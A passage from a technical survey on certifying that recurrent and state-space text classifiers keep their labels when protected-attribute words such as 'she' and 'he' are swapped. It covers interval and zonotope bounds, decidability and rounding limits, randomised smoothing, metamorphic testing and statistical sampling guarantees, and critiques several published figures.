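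Zonotopes worked on longer texts. Each step of an LSTM introduces new unknowns, so a practical zonotope keeps a limited number of them and puts the rest in a box. With 2,048 unknowns, the zonotope still certified at least a tenth of its initial radius on most reviews at 128 words for the GRU and at 512 words for the LSTM. At 1,024 words, it did so on no reviews for the GRU and on 14% to 58.5% for the LSTM, depending on the training run. Xie and Alanwar had predicted 80%. Keeping more unknowns made the zonotope work on longer texts.

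A smaller comparison, with 20 reviews per training run, suggests that the bounds lose precision when intervals are used to compute the range of values each gate can take. CROWN, a linear relaxation that uses planes as POPQORN and Prover do, needs these ranges first. It computes them with planes too, while a faster variant, CROWN-IBP, computes them with intervals. CROWN-IBP, like plain intervals, certified nothing from 64 words on. CROWN kept at least a tenth of its initial radius at 64 words on every review, but each bound took 160 to 181 seconds, so a thousand texts would take about two days. When only one word changes, running the network on every version of the text is far faster.

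### Recurrences that cause no extra loss

State-space models and some simplified recurrent networks update each number in the state separately, by the linear rule h_t = a_t × h_{t-1} + u_t. In Mamba and in minGRU, a GRU whose gate depends only on the input, the decay a_t lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the words. In S4D, an earlier state-space model, the decay is fixed. When the decays are real numbers between 0 and 1, interval bounds stay exact from step to step, because a higher old state always gives a higher new one. An actual choice of decays and inputs produces the upper limit at each step, and another produces the lower limit, so no unreachable values carry over to the next step.

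This holds once the ranges of a_t and u_t are known, but computing those ranges still loses precision. Suppose the old state is 1, "she" has a decay of 0.9 and adds 0.2, and "he" has a decay of 0.7 and adds 0.4. Both words give 1.1, but interval arithmetic combines the decay of one word with the addition of the other and gives a range from 0.9 to 1.3. If the next word has a decay of 0.5, this false width halves from 0.4 to 0.2, whereas in an LSTM it could have grown.

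| Layer | Factor on the old state | Loss across steps with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, minGRU | number from 0 to 1, set by the words | none |
| S4D, real | fixed number from 0 to 1 | none |
| S4D, complex | fixed rotation and shortening | can grow without limit |
| LSTM, GRU | gates that depend on the state itself | can grow until tanh caps it |

Xie and Alanwar's experiments agree with the theory. In the distance test, the certified radius grew between the nearest position and one 1,024 words back, by a median factor of 9.7 to 18 for Mamba and 24 to 58 for real S4D, because a distant word has less influence on the label. In a separate test that let every word vector move slightly, the interval bound on the label's lead fell hundreds to more than a hundred thousand times as fast as the true lead could, but this ratio hardly changed when the context grew from 256 to 4,096 words.

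A certificate therefore needs more than exactness in time. With the full synonym lists, no predictions could be certified for the ordinarily trained models, whatever their architecture.

Complex-valued S4D layers rotate pairs of numbers, as in the first example. Xie and Alanwar trained two such models, with clean accuracies of 88% and 84.5%, and bounded each with boxes and with disks. With boxes, the bound was about 10^65 times too loose on the review alone. With 1,024 words of context added, it exceeded the largest number the computer can represent on almost every review. With disks, the bound stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 times too loose at every length. For shifts of 10^−8 in an infinitely long context, disks certified 89% and 93.5% of reviews on the two models.

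Disks overstate the distance from the centre to the furthest reachable state by at most a factor of π/2 (about 1.57), and this factor does not grow with the length of the text. The guarantee requires a fixed rotation. If a layer's rotation depends on the words, no constant limits the overstatement, and Xie and Alanwar leave open which shape would suit such layers.

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) derives growth bound matrices, which limit a model's first derivatives, for LSTMs, convolutional networks and S4, the state-space model that preceded S4D. The later second-order method extends these limits. For S4, the matrix for one step can be computed directly from the weights, and adding its entries to the loss as a penalty reduced their sum from 7,375 to 4,219. However, this matrix covers only one word. A proof for a whole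 text would have to multiply such matrices of absolute values, and in the rotation example that product grows by 20% per step.

The same paper reports "84.3% certified robust accuracy" on film reviews, 16.7 points more than interval bounds, but its results table lists both numbers as accuracy under attack. A bidirectional LSTM trained with growth bounds classified 84.3% of reviews correctly under an attack that used one particular search for synonyms, and one trained with interval bounds classified 67.6% correctly. The 90.7% that Bouri and colleagues reported for the second-order method on the Yahoo dataset seems to be the same kind of figure. They put it 23.4% above the first-order method, which implies 67.3%, the score of the first-order method's convolutional network under that same attack. Both "certified" figures therefore appear to be upper limits on worst-case accuracy, not proven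 guarantees.

### Contexts of any length

For layers that are exact in time, a verifier can do without processing the text word by word to cover a very long context. Suppose that the same ranges repeat at every step. The decay a has centre a_c, radius a_r and upper limit a_hi, and the input u has centre u_c and radius u_r. The interval then converges to one with

```
centre   c* = u_c / (1 − a_c)
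radius   r* = (a_r |c*| + u_r) / (1 − a_hi)
```

With a decay of exactly 0.5 and inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, the state settles between 1.8 and 2.2. Xie and Alanwar extend the calculation to several layers and to a repeating passage of many words, where each word in each copy can change independently.

A certificate for the infinite context does not cover shorter contexts. Suppose the label depends on whether the state exceeds 1.45 after one further word with the same range of inputs. With an infinite context, that state is at least 1.8, so the label is certain, but with a context of one word it lies between 1.35 and 1.65, so the label can change. A certificate for every number of repetitions must start from a box containing both the initial state of zero and the final range, here everything from 0 to 2.2. The larger box certifies far fewer texts. On ordinarily trained models with shifts of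 10^−8, the infinite-context certificate held for 84% to 93.5% of reviews, while the certificate for every number of repetitions held for at most 0.5%.

Training can reduce this gap, but ordinary interval training can also lower its loss without narrowing the final interval. In Mamba and minGRU, new content enters the state with a weight that shrinks along with 1 − a. Moving a decay a from 0.99 to 0.9999 therefore leaves the final width unchanged, but the interval reaches only 5% of that width by the end of a 512-word review. In a first round of experiments, Mamba and minGRU models lost their infinite-context certificates, mostly because of channels that decay this slowly.

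In a second round, Xie and Alanwar included the bound for every number of repetitions in the loss and limited each channel's memory so that the weight of old content falls to about 37% within at most 512 words. With synonym substitution in both the context and the review, the minGRU-type models averaged 83.7% clean accuracy over three training runs. They held a certificate covering any number of repetitions of the context passage for 72.2% of reviews, 2.8 percentage points less than for the reviews alone. Mamba models trained the same way kept 99% of their certificates, but their clean accuracy fell below 78% in two of three runs.

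The limit on memory makes the models lose information from earlier text. After a review and 4,096 neutral words, the state of these minGRU-type models contained no detectable evidence of the review in any of the three runs. Old content keeps at most 0.03% of its weight over that distance. This is acceptable for a classifier of single comments, but not for one that judges a whole conversation. On a separate task that required memory, only a limit of 2,048 words, twice the distance the model had to remember, kept the certificates and reduced memory performance by less than five points.

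Each certificate also covers only one given passage. Xie and Alanwar tried to certify reviews against every context built from a fixed list of words. This succeeded for 75.7% of reviews with minGRU and 85.5% with Mamba when the context was a single repeated word, but for none when the list had eight words.

The result for the reviews alone is more useful for protected attributes. It suggests that a minGRU classifier is a better candidate for interval certificates than an LSTM of similar accuracy, though nobody has yet tested this with identity words.

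### How hard an exact answer is

How hard it is to verify a recurrent network exactly depends on how long the text may be and how precisely the network computes.

No algorithm can decide, for every recurrent classifier, whether it is fair on all possible texts. This follows from a version of Rice's theorem, a classical result about computer programs, that Dantsin and Wolpert (2024) prove in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their version states that no algorithm can decide, for all recurrent networks, any property that depends only on the function a network computes and that some networks have and others lack. Stability under attribute substitution is such a property. A network that labels every text harmless has it, and one that flags only texts containing "she" does not. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) had already shown, in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted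 Language Recognizers*, that no algorithm can decide whether two simple recurrent networks with rational weights are equivalent.

*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) proves a similar result for state-space models. No algorithm can decide in general whether some text makes a given model output 1. The proof starts from a simple computer with two counters, because no algorithm can decide in general whether such a computer ever stops. The text lists the computer's steps. The model's first layer tracks the counters, the second recovers the previous step and checks the current one, and the third adds up the errors. The model outputs 1 only if the list has no errors and ends with the computer stopping, so deciding whether such a text exists would also decide whether the computer stops. The same difficulty applies to fairness. If a classifier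 lets "she" and "he" affect the label only when the rest of the text is such a list, it is unfair if and only if the computer stops.

The construction needs texts of unlimited length and a counter that never overflows, although the number of bits only has to grow with the logarithm of the length. With a fixed number of bits, the question becomes decidable. The model then has finitely many states, and if a state occurs twice in a text, deleting the words in between leaves the output unchanged. Checking all texts up to a certain length is therefore enough. For L layers, d dimensions and b bits, Alsmann and Lange give that length as

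```
2^(2 L d b)
```

A model with two layers, 64 dimensions and 32-bit numbers would require texts of up to 2^8192 words. Better algorithms use little memory, but for models with diagonal decays the problem is PSPACE-complete, even with six bits per number. This means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. If the text has a stated maximum length, the problem is NP-complete.

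Exact verification can be hard even for small networks. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a network only four units wide that repeatedly processes its own output. Deciding whether it can reach a forbidden region is NP-complete if the number of steps is written out in full, as when a text is given word by word. The problem is far harder if the number of steps is given in binary, and undecidable if there is no limit on the steps. The network receives only an initial state, with no new words, and calculates with exact fractions. It also multiplies small differences by four whenever the computer it simulates moves along its memory. Bournez and colleagues believe that networks that never enlarge differences avoid the two hardest cases. If so, contraction would make exact verification easier, even though it does not keep intervals narrow.

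Certifying one text avoids undecidability, since its substitution set is finite, but the work can still grow exponentially. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) try to reduce this work. They look for a condition that holds at every step and use it to turn the problem into one about an ordinary network, instead of copying the network once per word. They report speeds orders of magnitude above earlier methods, though only up to a length chosen in advance. These hardness results don't explain why intervals widen, because boxes fail even on the easy rotation example, where computing the disk's radius takes one multiplication and one addition per step.

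### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Most certificates apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed classifier rounds the result of nearly every operation. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates do not apply to a deployed 32-bit network. They also state that rounding alone can invalidate such proofs, citing 2021 work by Kai Jia and Martin Rinard and by Zombori and colleagues.

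Rounding affects both the verifier's calculations and the classifier itself. The verifier may round an upper limit down, which would make the method unsound. Outward rounding prevents this by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. Xie and Alanwar rechecked their main certificates this way, but not those from disks, zonotopes or CROWN. Outward rounding does not account for rounding in the classifier, whose score may differ from the exact network's score.

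A verifier could add an allowance for the classifier's rounding at every step. In a layer with a decay of 0.99, the allowances add up to at most 100 times the error of a single step, which is negligible for 32-bit numbers. In an LSTM, the interval map would enlarge the allowances like any other uncertainty. At the lowest growth rate measured, 1.17 per word, a rounding error of 6 × 10^−8 grows to an interval of radius about 0.5 after 100 words.

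Lower precision can change how the network behaves. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in deployed models, has no number between 0.9961 and 1. A decay above about 0.998 rounds to 1, so the contents of a channel with a memory of more than about 512 words would never decay. The formula for the infinite context then divides by zero, although the certificate for the network in exact arithmetic remains correct.

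Running every version of a text through the deployed classifier avoids the problem, because the labels already include the effects of rounding. The proof holds as long as the classifier keeps the same precision and rounding method.

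## Statistical guarantees from sampling the model

Bounds computed inside an LSTM widen as the text gets longer and ignore rounding in the deployed classifier. Methods that, like enumeration, only run the classifier and use its outputs avoid both problems. A longer text only makes each run slower. The drawback is that their guarantee may apply to a new classifier built from many runs of the original, or may limit how often failures occur without ruling them out.

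### Voting over random replacements

Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the label with the most votes. Researchers had developed it mainly for images when Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, adapted it to synonym substitution. Their method uses two lists for each word x. The first contains the permitted substitutes, which the certificate has to cover. The second, P_x, contains the words that may randomly replace x before each vote. The share of votes for label c is

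```
g(X, c) = probability that f(Z) = c
```

where f is the original classifier and Z is a copy of the text X in which every word has been drawn at random from its own list P_x.

Suppose someone exchanges x for a permitted substitute x'. The random copies now draw from P_x' instead of P_x. Words on both lists are still drawn equally often, and f labels the resulting copies as before, so only the words that are on one list but not the other can change the vote. If the lists have equal length, this gives

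```
overlap(x) = smallest share of P_x that is also in P_x', over all permitted x'
q          = 1 − overlap(x_1) × overlap(x_2) × ... × overlap(x_L)

|g(X', c) − g(X, c)| ≤ q     for every permitted text X'
```

The winning label's vote share can fall by at most q and its rival's can rise by at most q, so the label still wins if its lead exceeds 2q. With two labels, this means a vote share above 0.5 + q. Ye and colleagues prove that no better bound exists for a method that uses only the vote shares.

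Take a text with two replaceable words, each with an overlap of 95%. Then q = 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, and the winning label needs more than 59.75% of the vote. The true share is unknown, so Ye and colleagues estimate it from 5,000 random copies and allow for sampling error. For two labels and a 1% chance of a wrong certificate, the allowance is

```
√( (ln 100 + ln 2) / (2 × 5,000) ) = 0.023
```

The observed share must therefore exceed 62.1%, so a text with 3,400 of 5,000 votes for "harmless" (68%) gets a certificate. The requirement rises to 92.4% with ten such words, and with thirteen even a unanimous vote is not enough.

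Longer random lists overlap more, but they also obscure the meaning of the text. The table shows how the maximum list length affected a convolutional network on film reviews.

| Maximum length of the random list | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Interval bounds certified 79.74% in the same comparison. Smoothing had a larger advantage on Amazon reviews with five labels (24.92% against 14.00%). It also worked for BERT, and the smoothed BERT reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on film reviews. An ordinary BERT, without smoothing, had a clean accuracy of 91% but only 20.1% under attack. All these results concern synonyms, and none of the models was recurrent. Pruksachatkun and colleagues later measured the group fairness of a BERT trained with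 smoothing.

### Closed lists of attribute words

Protected attributes suit this method better than synonyms do. If "she" and "he" both draw from the list {she, he}, and "her" and "his" both draw from {her, his}, every version of "She hates her boss" produces the same random copies, so q = 0. Synonym lists overlap completely only in small groups, because chains of synonyms can connect thousands of words, and in larger groups each word draws from its own 100 nearest neighbours. The random list for "gay" must therefore come from the list of identity terms and not from nearby words in the embedding. Otherwise "gay" and "Muslim" might share no replacements, and q would be 1.

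The LSTM in the invented example scored the four versions of the sentence 0.30, 0.36, 0.55 and 0.44, so it labels three of them harmless and one toxic. The smoothed classifier gives "harmless" 75% of the vote for each of the four, which is enough for a certificate. The guarantee holds only if the smoothed classifier is deployed in place of the original network.

With q = 0, smoothing differs from averaging over the whole substitution set only in that it counts labels rather than averaging scores, and uses a sample of the versions rather than all of them. Sampling reduces computation when the lists are long. For example, a text with four names, each from a list of fifty, needs 5,000 runs instead of 6,250,000.

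Sampling reintroduces a small inequality because the certificate applies to the true vote share, which the deployed classifier only estimates. If the true share is 55% and the classifier uses 101 random copies, the wrong label wins about 16% of the time. Two versions of the same text would then get different labels about a quarter of the time. Using the same random choices for every version solves this. If the lists are identical, every version then produces the same copies and always gets the same label, even with a single copy. The result is the placeholder filter described earlier, with a randomly chosen group word as the placeholder.

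Smoothing can also add random noise to the word vectors. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of noise on an LSTM and BERT, using news articles and reviews. It certified predictions against synonym substitution and word reordering, insertion and deletion, with an average certified accuracy of 81.7%. These experiments show that smoothing works on a recurrent classifier, but again they don't show this for attribute words.

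Noise on vectors is a poor fit for words that lie far apart. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the standard result guarantees the label within a distance of

```
R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )
```

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two labels and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With shares of 99% and 1%, R is 2.33σ. In a 50-dimensional embedding where each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, two unrelated words are about 10 apart. Covering that distance would take noise more than four times as large as the spread of the vectors themselves, and little of the text would survive it.

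### Testing and smoothing for gender

Ma, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Metamorphic Testing and Certified Mitigation of Fairness Violations in NLP Models*, applied smoothing directly to a protected attribute. They first looked for fairness violations with metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique for programs whose correct output is unknown. The tester checks whether the program's outputs satisfy a known relation, such as sin(x) = sin(π − x) for a sine function. For fairness, the relation is that a text keeps its label when the gender of a person in it changes.

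Their tool finds nouns that refer to people by looking them up in ConceptNet, a public database of relations between words. It then alters the text in one of two ways. The first uses arithmetic on word vectors:

```
vector(actor) + vector(female) − vector(male)  ≈  vector(actress)
```

The second inserts an adjective such as "male" before a neutral noun that has no adjective yet. A fluency filter removes awkward results.

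Of 20,000 samples from film reviews, 17,165 mentioned a person, and the tool produced 174,183 altered texts from them. About 82% of these came from inserting an adjective. Such insertions test whether naming a gender matters, not whether exchanging one gender for the other does. Ma and colleagues ran the texts through two models of their own and three commercial sentiment services, which received fewer texts because they limit input length.

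| System | Altered texts tested | Changed labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 28,425 | 197 | 0.69% |
| Google | 30,504 | 140 | 0.46% |
| Microsoft | 28,721 | 104 | 0.36% |
| Convolutional network | 174,183 | 1,111 | 0.64% |
| Logistic regression | 174,183 | 1,322 | 0.76% |

Replacing "uncle" with "aunt" changed the Amazon service's classification of one review from negative to positive, and replacing "brothers" with "sisters" changed the Microsoft service's classification of another from positive to negative. Most violations in the commercial services came from changed nouns. Ma and colleagues suspect that these services remove some gendered adjectives before classifying.

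To repair a model, they add a layer that combines its scores for the original text x_0 and a set S of k altered versions. The combined scores f satisfy what they call (ε, k)-fairness:

```
f(x) ≤ e^ε × f(x')     for all x, x' in S together with x_0
```

With ε = 0.1, no version's score for a label can exceed another's by more than 10.5%. With ε = 0, all scores are equal. The layer builds on randomised response, a survey technique in which people answer a sensitive question truthfully only some of the time. In its usual form for more than two options, the weights are

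```
the text itself          e^ε / (e^ε + k)
each other version         1 / (e^ε + k)
```

Two versions of a text then combine the same k + 1 scores with different weights. Each score's weight differs between the two versions by at most a factor of e^ε, so the totals also differ by at most that factor. The proof involves no sampling error because the layer runs the model on every version in the set, which took about eleven runs per text on average.

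Applied to the invented LSTM, these weights give the following probabilities of toxicity:

| Version | LSTM alone | ε = 0.1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She hates her boss | 0.30 | 0.410 | 0.343 | 0.319 |
| He hates his boss | 0.36 | 0.411 | 0.380 | 0.369 |
| He hates her boss | 0.55 | 0.416 | 0.497 | 0.526 |
| She hates his boss | 0.44 | 0.413 | 0.429 | 0.435 |

At ε = 3, the third version is labelled toxic again, although all four versions still satisfy the definition. Like Garg and colleagues' tolerance, even a small ε limits how much the scores can differ, in this case by ratio, but doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. With two labels and ε = 0.1, the label is guaranteed to stay the same only if its smoothed probability is above about 0.548.

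The experiments show the same gap between ratio and label. At ε = 0.1, the layer removed on average more than 98% of the violations found earlier, so a few texts still changed their label despite the guarantee. At ε = 10, where the other versions have almost no weight, it removed none for three of the five systems and 10.6% for Microsoft's service. It removed 99.3% for Google's service, but this has little to do with fairness. Google's service returns a score whose sign determines the label, and a score of exactly zero means "neutral". Most of its violations were shifts to "neutral", and even a tiny contribution from another version moves the score away from zero.

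For comparison, Ma and colleagues retrained the logistic regression on altered texts, after which 23.4% of its violations remained. The smoothing layer left a smaller share whenever ε was below 1.8. They report the extra computing time but not the accuracy of the smoothed models, so the effect of smoothing on accuracy is unknown.

The guarantee can also fail because of how the layer builds its set. The proof compares versions within one fixed set, but a deployed layer creates a new set for each text it receives. From "soldiers" it generates "male soldiers". But when it receives "male soldiers", it neither adds another adjective nor removes the existing one, so the new set doesn't include "soldiers". The two texts then have different averages, and the guarantee no longer covers the pair. A fixed, closed list of exchanges would avoid this problem.

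The layer needs only the model's scores, so it would work for an LSTM, but Ma and colleagues did not test a recurrent network. They also left attributes other than gender to future work.

### Group rates for an LSTM

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness*, did verify a recurrent text classifier for protected attributes. It was an LSTM with eight cells, trained on the Jigsaw collection of 313,000 online comments, and it classified 92% of them correctly as toxic or non-toxic. The property they verified concerns rates:

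```
|P(toxic | group i) − P(toxic | group j)| ≤ 0.1     for all groups i and j
```

This is a form of group fairness called demographic parity. Unlike equalised odds, it does not depend on whether the comments are actually toxic. A perfectly accurate classifier fails it if comments about one group are toxic much more often than comments about another.

Their method approximates the network by a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other one. They run the network on sampled comments and record the states each comment passes through. The probability of moving from state p to state r is then the number of observed moves from p to r, divided by all moves from p. Sampling continues until the number of moves n from every state satisfies

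```
n ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2m/δ) × [ 1/4 − (d − 2ε/3)² ]
```

Here m is the number of states, and d is the largest distance between any of the state's transition probabilities and 1/2. To estimate the difference between two groups to within 0.01 with 90% confidence, Sun and colleagues set ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.05 for each group's rate.

| Attribute | States | Sampled comments | Largest difference | Time |
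|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 10 | 35,250 | 0.0756 | 29.6 minutes |
| Race | 7 | 30,550 | 0.0007 | 27.3 minutes |

Both results are below the threshold of 0.1, so the LSTM passes. Most of the time went into finding synonyms, running the LSTM and drawing enough comments that mention a group.

In these tests, the chain's only states besides the starting point were the groups and the two predictions. The probability of moving from "Black" to "toxic" is the share of sampled comments in that group that the LSTM classifies as toxic. The chain adds almost nothing to counting frequencies, and a standard confidence interval for two proportions would serve the same purpose.

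The stated precision is also doubtful. Estimating a probability near 1/2 takes the most data, but the formula uses the transition furthest from 1/2, and a transition that never occurs is as far from 1/2 as possible. For a network that predicts income, with gender as the protected attribute, this reading requires about 1,400 samples per gender, close to half of the 2,850 that Sun and colleagues report in total. The network gave the positive label to 84.8% of women and 88.0% of men. At that sample size, the usual 90% margin for the difference is about 0.02, twice the intended error. The network still passes easily because the difference is only 0.031. The LSTM's result for religion is closer to the threshold and depends more on the true margin.

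Adding states for the network's hidden cells gives a richer chain, which Sun and colleagues use to look for the causes of unfairness. Their illustrative chain for the Jigsaw LSTM divides the values of one cell into two clusters and race into three groups. It gives these probabilities of a toxic label:

```
White    0.0263
Black    0.0362
Others   0.0112
```

The largest difference is 0.025, about 36 times the 0.0007 in the main results for race. The two chains use different groups and different states, and Sun and colleagues do not reconcile the figures. Chains with hidden states also assume that a comment's group no longer matters once the comment reaches a cluster. The real LSTM may still carry information about the group in its other cells, and drawing more samples does not correct the resulting error.

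A threshold of 0.1 is lenient when toxic labels are rare. In the illustrative figures, the chain marks comments in the group "Black" as toxic more than three times as often as those in "Others", and it would still pass.

The result also doesn't cover attribute substitution. Sun and colleagues generated each sample by taking a random training comment and replacing one random word with a synonym. They never swapped the group word and compared the two labels. Suppose an LSTM flags 30 of 1,000 comments about Christians and 30 of 1,000 about Muslims, but would label all 60 harmless if the two group words were swapped. The difference in rates is zero, but at least 60 comments have a label that changes with the group word.

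For religion, they also adjusted the weights of the three cells that contributed most to the difference. The difference fell from 0.0756 to 0.0590, and accuracy fell from 91.7% to 91.0%. Unlike counting labels, this step requires access to the network's internals.

### How rarely a label changes

Sampling can also address substitution directly. An auditor can draw 1,000 comments at random, run every permitted version of each through the classifier, and count the comments whose label changes. This check determines exactly whether each sampled comment is unstable, so only the choice of comments is random. An exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval then bounds the share of unstable comments in the source of the sample.

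If none of the 1,000 comments is unstable, the upper limit p is the failure rate at which such a clean sample would still occur 5% of the time:

```
(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.0030
```

With 95% confidence, at most 0.30% of comments are unstable. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side and gives an upper limit of 0.37%. One unstable comment in the sample raises the one-sided limit to 0.47%, and five raise it to about 1.05%. If the sample has no unstable comments, the one-sided limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so showing that fewer than one comment in 10,000 is unstable takes a sample of about 30,000 comments, all of them stable.

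The same calculation applies to past experiments. The pronoun swap by De-Arteaga and colleagues changed a recurrent network's prediction for 4.6% of 99,335 biographies. If those biographies are a random sample of their source, the share for the whole source is between about 4.5% and 4.7%. Unlike a collection of individual certificates, this estimate covers untested biographies from the same source.

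*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applies such intervals to large language models. It presents a programming language for describing a random source of prompts and the behaviour a model should show. The system draws independent prompts, runs the model and computes the interval. One Lumos program encodes the bias test from *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2024). Each sample is a set of prompts that share a random prefix and differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender. The prefix mixes instructions from a jailbreak (a text meant to defeat a model's safety training) with further provocations. A separate classifier judges whether the responses treat the groups alike, and the interval bounds the probability that they do.

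The interval is valid only if the samples are independent and the test stays the same. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require that nothing carries over from one run to the next and that the judging classifier does not change. The interval describes that classifier's outputs, so it includes the effect of any mistakes in them. Testing a text classifier such as an LSTM does not require a judging classifier, because the test only has to compare labels.

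Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two responses can differ even when the prompts are identical. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that benchmarks based on paired prompts implicitly treat every difference between responses as an effect of the protected attribute. It also cites recent work that removes this source of difference by using the same random choices for both responses. An ordinary LSTM classifier has no such randomness, but a smoothed one does, unless all versions share their random copies.

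Chaudhary and colleagues argue that the space of prompts is so large that a deployed language model will inevitably fail on some of them, so the strongest possible guarantee is a probability. This argument is weaker for a classifier and a short list of attribute words, because running the classifier on every version of the text, or hiding the words from it, gives a full proof.

A low failure rate is a much weaker guarantee than a proof that no substitution changes the label. Suppose a text has 7,776 versions and 1,000 random ones all receive the same label. With 95% confidence, at most 0.30% of the versions, or 23, have a different label. If only one version has a different label, 1,000 random draws miss it about 88% of the time. SAFER also uses random draws, but it can rule out any change in its smoothed label because that label depends on a vote share, which a sample estimates well. Sampling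 can't do the same for the original classifier, because its label on the worst version does not depend on any average.

The rate also applies only to texts from the same source as the sample. A classifier tested on film reviews may fail more often on political comments, and a user who searches for a damaging substitution does not choose texts at random. Even when the source matches, a rate of 0.30% could mean up to 30,000 unstable comments a day for a service that handles ten million.

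## Certificates for gender and identity words, and what they leave out

Most of the bounds and smoothing methods described so far were designed for synonyms, and few researchers have tried them on words that name groups of people. Besides Ma and colleagues' smoothing layer for gender, there are two main attempts. Pruksachatkun and colleagues trained convolutional networks with interval bounds and BERT with SAFER's random replacements, then measured how differently the models treated groups. Chen and colleagues certified small transformers for gender words. Neither study used a recurrent network, but most of the difficulties they met come from the words and the data, so the same difficulties would arise with an LSTM.

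### Training on synonyms, measuring groups

Pruksachatkun and colleagues asked whether a classifier that withstands word substitution also treats groups more equally. They used 1.4 million Jigsaw comments to train toxicity classifiers and the Bias in Bios collection, from De-Arteaga and colleagues, to train occupation classifiers. They measured inequality by adding up how far each group's rate lies from the overall rate:

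```
FPED = Σ_z |FPR_z − FPR_overall|
TPED = Σ_z |TPR_z − TPR_overall|
```

For toxicity, FPR_z is the share of harmless comments mentioning group z that the model flags, and TPR_z is the share of toxic ones that it catches. Equalised odds holds if the differences in each rate, summed over the groups, are zero. The Jigsaw groups cover four gender categories and several sexual orientations, so a total of 0.5 does not mean that any single group differs by 50 points. For the biographies, only the true positive rates of men and women were compared.

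Each model came in three versions: ordinary training, robust training with synonym lists, and robust training with the same lists plus gender pairs such as "he" and "she". These are the Jigsaw results:

| Model | AUC | FPED | TPED | Total gap | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 0.957 | 0.197 | 0.311 | 0.508 | 27.0% |
| Interval bounds, synonyms | 0.913 | 0.005 | 0.179 | 0.184 | 93.4% |
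| Interval bounds, gender pairs added | 0.947 | 0.062 | 0.175 | 0.237 | 91.2% |
| BERT, ordinary | 0.914 | 0.290 | 0.263 | 0.553 | 95.0% |
| Smoothing, synonyms | 0.918 | 0.144 | 0.142 | 0.286 | 96.7% |
| Smoothing, gender pairs added | 0.968 | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.347 | 91.7% |

Training with interval bounds reduced the total gap from 0.508 to 0.184, while the AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.913. The certified accuracy of 93.4% applies to synonym substitutions and does not cover swapping "she" for "he".

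More than half of the improvement came from false positives, where the gap between groups almost disappeared. This may be partly because the classifier flags few comments as toxic, which would keep its false positive rate close to zero for every group and so keep the gap small. Pruksachatkun and colleagues point out a similar problem with TPED, which is zero for a model that catches no toxic comments, but they do not report the rates themselves. Only about 8% of Jigsaw comments are toxic, so a classifier that called every comment harmless would have a certified accuracy of about 92%, close to the figures for all four robust models.

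On the biographies, robust training had a smaller effect on the gap:

| Model | Performance | TPED | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 0.787 | 0.131 | 11.5% |
| Interval bounds, synonyms | 0.743 | 0.127 | 70.2% |
| Interval bounds, gender pairs added | 0.749 | 0.104 | 71.1% |
| BERT, ordinary | 0.796 | 0.148 | 16.4% |
| Smoothing, synonyms | 0.744 | 0.134 | 72.6% |
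| Smoothing, gender pairs added | 0.761 | 0.097 | 73.3% |

Adding gender pairs narrowed the gap on the biographies and widened it on Jigsaw, for both kinds of model. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest that the list's coverage explains the difference. The list swaps words for men and women, the two groups compared in the biographies. The Jigsaw comparisons also include transgender, non-binary, gay, lesbian and bisexual people, for whom the list has no words.

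This explains why the pairs helped little on Jigsaw, but not why they did harm, since the synonym lists also lacked those exchanges. For the convolutional network, the deterioration came entirely from false positives, while TPED improved slightly and the AUC rose. Perhaps the network with gender pairs flagged more comments, which left more room for the groups' rates to differ. The differences may also be partly due to chance, because the tables give one figure per model and no variation between training runs.

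The researchers used LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, to see whether the models relied less on gendered words. In 488 Jigsaw comments, gendered words appeared 37 times among the five most influential words for the ordinary convolutional network and 23 times for the one with interval bounds. But the researchers had selected comments that the ordinary network wrongly called toxic and the other classified correctly, which favours the network with bounds.

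### Comparing word distances with a certified radius

Chen and colleagues turned rows of the 1994 US census into sentences, with phrases such as "sex is female, marital status is Divorced", and trained transformers to predict whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Their method shapes the word vectors first and verifies afterwards. For two words at distance d, the training loss is

```
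related words (two gender words, or synonyms)    α · d
unrelated words                                  max(0, m − d)
```

Minimising the loss pulls related words together and pushes unrelated words at least m apart. For gender words, they set α to 1,000 and m to 1. They then froze the vectors and trained the transformer on top of them.

For each test sentence, a binary search finds the largest radius ε_max for which a zonotope calculation can prove that the label stays the same when every word's vector moves by up to ε_max in each coordinate. The sentence gets a certificate if

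```
δ ≤ ε_max
```

where δ is the largest distance from one gender word to another.

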